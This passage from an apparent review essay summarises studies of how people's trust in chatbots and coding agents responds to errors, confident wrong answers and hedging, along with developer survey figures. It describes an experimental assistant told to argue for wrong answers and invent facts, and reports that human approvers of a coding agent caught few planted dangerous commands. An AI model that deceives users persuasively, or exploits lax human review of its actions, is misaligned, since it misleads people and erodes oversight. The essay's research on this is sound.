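### When a chatbot gives wrong advice

People rely less on a chatbot after they learn that it has made errors, but about as much as before if they don't find out. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 123 students answer 30 hard questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Every student then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In the first four conversations, the assistant was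 always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with them.

On the fifth question, 95 percent of students adopted the assistant's answer if its previous four answers had all been right, 80 percent if half had been right, and 61 percent if all had been wrong. The last figure is striking because each question had only two possible answers, so students could use an assistant that was always wrong to find the right answer by choosing the other one. However, four errors are too few to be sure that an assistant is always wrong, and students had little confidence on the fifth question.

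Another 128 students had the same conversations but never learned the correct answers. They followed the assistant about 90 percent of the time, whatever its record. In a third experiment, Jones and colleagues assigned students at random to get feedback or not. This time the last question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students it won over:

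| Student's confidence on the last question | Assistant's earlier record | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Always right | 90% | 95% |
| Low | Always wrong | 89% | 61% |
| High | Always right | 38% | 67% |
| High | Always wrong | 48% | 21% |

When confidence was low, learning of four errors reduced reliance by 28 points, while learning of four successes raised it by only 5. Reliance had little room to rise, because students without feedback already followed the assistant 90 percent of the time. When confidence was high and reliance started near the middle of the scale, the successes raised it by 29 points and the errors reduced it by 27. This pattern suggests that the familiar imbalance, in which errors lower reliance more than successes raise it, appears mainly when reliance is already high. The exact sizes are uncertain because the groups were small and the low-confidence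 results compare two separate experiments.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people at first rely heavily on a chatbot and lose trust as they learn of its errors. The 29-point gain does not fit this conclusion well. It was also harmful, because everyone who followed the assistant on that last question gave up a correct answer.

Students without feedback had some sense of which assistant was worse. When asked on a seven-point scale how often the assistant had been wrong, they rated the always-wrong one 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0, yet they followed both equally on the last question. The assistant's ability to argue probably made students more likely to follow it. In the third experiment, 17 percent of students who got only a one-line hint with an answer and no reasons switched to that answer, compared with 42 percent of those who had a conversation. In a fourth experiment, students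 showed the opposite of algorithm aversion. They followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83 against 65 percent), and a good record helped the AI advisers more.

The assistant was allowed to invent facts, which makes it more like a skilled liar than an ordinary chatbot that makes mistakes. The experiments also do not test whether trust recovers, because they included only one conversation after the assistant's four errors.

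Errors in an AI's reasoning can go unnoticed, just as wrong answers can. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who missed a flaw in an AI's reasoning reported trusting it almost as much as if the reasoning had been sound, while those who spotted the flaw reported much less trust. Outside the laboratory, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how made-up answers from chatbots had affected their trust. Of those asked, 49 percent reported no change, 20 percent a minor fall and 31 percent a significant loss. Some in the last group had not known that chatbots invent things until the survey showed them an example. Those whose trust did not change may have expected errors from the start; one described "great trust with a healthy degree of skepticism".

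People also responded only mildly to errors in an experiment with money at stake. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams from written prompts. It failed on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. If they had expected it to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, a try would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, so bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. Participants had to write their own prompts, though, and may have doubted their own prompting as well as the tool.

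Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids by 23 cents and failures on complicated ones by 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. Madhavan and colleagues found in 2006 that errors on easy tasks reduced trust more than errors on hard ones. The results may differ because Anthis and colleagues showed participants every error. If errors on easy tasks usually do more damage because they are the only ones people notice, the difference should shrink when people see them all.

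### Confident errors and slow recovery

Chatbots often sound as sure of a wrong answer as of a right one. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to test how this affects trust. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned whether they were correct. For a control group, the stated confidence was a good guide throughout. For another group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong but had high stated confidence.

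The control group bet about 7 cents on average and the other group about 5. A single confident error lowered bets by half a cent, which could be due to chance. Three errors lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4, but seven or nine lowered them no more than five did.

Bets then stayed low. People who had seen five confident errors bet an average of 5.4 cents up to question 40 and 5.3 cents after it, while the control group bet 6.6 and 6.8 cents. Trust in the milk plant and the swerving car recovered much faster.

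Participants may have been sensible to stay cautious. Apart from the five planted errors, which came in a row, every answer with a stated confidence above 55 percent was right, so they had learned a rule that always held until those errors. Anyone who kept count would have found about two-thirds of the answers with more than 70 percent confidence wrong by question 15, and about a quarter wrong by the end of the session. The AI also kept making ordinary mistakes, on 30 percent of the remaining questions. Because people bet on their own judgement of each answer, a low bet may reflect doubt about their ability to judge the AI's answers as well as doubt about the AI itself.

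Dhuliawala and colleagues did not include a group that saw five wrong answers in a row with low confidence, which would have been the obvious comparison. Their third group saw five right answers with low confidence, which lowered bets less than the confident errors did. People do seem to forgive errors made with low confidence, though the evidence is indirect. The control group saw about 18 wrong answers over the session, nearly all with fairly low confidence, and its bets still rose.

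Such warnings also help people reject wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59 percent of an AI's wrong answers when it sounded sure and 34 percent when the experimenters had it hedge exactly those answers. An AI that must decide for itself when to hedge will miss some errors. When the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty, acceptance of the wrong answers it did not hedge rose slightly, from 56 to 62 percent. The rise may be chance, but it is also what we would expect if people take an unhedged answer, like an alarm's silence, as a sign that nothing is wrong.

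*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) found that a chatbot kept its credibility when it corrected its own mistake. Corrections from other sources changed people's beliefs just as well but left the chatbot less credible.

The older paper *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) had already found that trust in an AI's advice usually grew gradually as people saw how its predictions turned out, but dropped suddenly right after they had followed the AI when they would have done better alone.

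### From one subject to another

A chatbot may be good at trivia and bad at arithmetic, but errors in one subject also lower users' trust in the other. Dhuliawala and colleagues repeated the betting game with maths and trivia questions, and planted confident errors in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the subject with the errors and by 0.53 cents, just over half as much, on the other.

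Biswas and colleagues found a weaker connection. Their 240 participants worked with the same simulated AI on three tasks in random order. The AI was right 30 percent of the time at checking grammar, 60 percent at planning trips and 90 percent at answering questions about pictures. Participants chose whether to answer each question themselves or leave it to the AI, then estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right. For every 10 points higher their estimate was at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next task was 3 to 4 points higher.

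Biswas and colleagues' standard, under which a rational person would start each task afresh, seems too strict. Someone who knows little about how an AI works has reason to suspect that a system that is bad at grammar is poor in general. Whether people carry over too much from one task to the next depends on how strongly an AI's skills are actually correlated.

Within a task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. The main analysis used a single updating rate for successes and failures, so it does not show whether failures changed estimates more than successes did. Participants handed a question to the AI mainly when they expected it to answer correctly, which fits Lee and Moray's account of trust and use. But the paper's abstract and introduction are inconsistent about whether self-confidence had a separate effect.

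### Developers who use tools they distrust

Software developers have adopted AI quickly but report trusting it less. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44 percent used AI tools in 2023, 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, the share who trust the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43 to 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*.

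The newest survey seems to show a dramatic reversal. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87 percent of respondents have some level of trust in AI output, up from 31 percent a year earlier. But the two figures are not comparable, because the company changed the possible answers. These were the choices in 2026:

| Answer | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
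| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

The 87 percent combines four of these answers, three of which are conditional. A developer who chose the first answer might well have said in 2025 that they did not trust AI to be accurate.

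The answers also help explain how use can rise while trust falls. Lee and Moray's rule gives the operator two options, automatic or manual. A developer has a third, which is to let the AI write the code and then check it. Suppose a job takes $h$ minutes by hand, getting and checking the AI's version takes $c$ minutes, and the AI is right with probability $p$. A developer who redoes the failures by hand will spend

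$$c + (1-p)\,h$$

minutes on average, which is less than $h$ whenever $p$ is greater than $c/h$. If the job takes an hour and the check takes ten minutes, an AI that is right half of the time saves 20 minutes. It would be worth using even if it were right only one time in five, although nobody should trust such code without checking it.

This works only if errors are easy to find. ADTmag (2026) describes a persistent complaint about AI code that looks plausible and compiles but still wastes time. If checking takes 40 minutes instead of ten, the developer loses ten minutes by using the same AI. So developers use AI where they can judge the result. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 percent of those who develop with AI use it to write code in familiar areas, while 20 percent use it to deploy, run or fix live systems.

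Average trust can also fall without anyone losing trust. Suppose 60 out of 100 developers use AI and half of them trust it. The next year another 20 start using it, perhaps because their employers insist, and only two of them trust it. The share of users who trust it falls from 50 to 40 percent, although none of the original 60 has changed their mind.

People who use AI more often view it more positively. In 2026, 71 percent of daily users viewed AI favourably, compared with 62 percent of all respondents. In an earlier poll, Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47 percent of weekly users and 38 percent of daily users named lack of trust as a barrier to learning with AI. Experience may build trust, but people who trust a tool also use it more often, and we cannot tell from these surveys how much each explains the pattern. Our World in Data notes that the respondents are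 not a random sample, since regular visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey.

None of these figures tracks the same developer before and after an error, so they don't show whether an error lowers trust more than a success raises it, or how quickly trust recovers. There is no sign of a general return to manual work, but individual developers may still write a program by hand after an AI has failed at it.

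### Supervising a coding agent

Records of how people use coding agents come closer to the measurements at the milk plant. Anthropic published such figures for Claude Code in February 2026. Users had to approve each of the agent's actions unless they changed the settings. New users let it work without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share was more than 40 percent among people with at least 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises the figures. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for new users.

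Users who interrupt an agent more often don't necessarily trust it less. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one and so seldom needs to interrupt, while a user who lets the agent run has to step in to stop it. Experienced users seem to have stopped approving actions in advance and instead supervise the agent as it works, much as a driver who lets the car steer may still take the wheel.

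Anthropic's report, reproduced in The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), interprets the gradual rise in work done without approval as a steady build-up of trust, though it adds that some users may just be changing the default setting to suit their preferences. The experienced group also leaves out people who lost trust and quit after 20 sessions, which would make trust appear to grow even if no one's trust grew. Anthropic could test the effect of failures by comparing how often the same people let the agent work without approval just before and just after it damaged their work.

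Users who do approve each action may not be looking closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97 percent of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. Most of the single-action requests are probably harmless, so the high acceptance rate doesn't prove complacency. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

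People in the flight simulations also missed more failures late in a session than early. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the requests with an automatic check. On 14 August 2026 it made that check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Later figures on how often the agent works without a person's approval will therefore reflect this default as well as users' trust.
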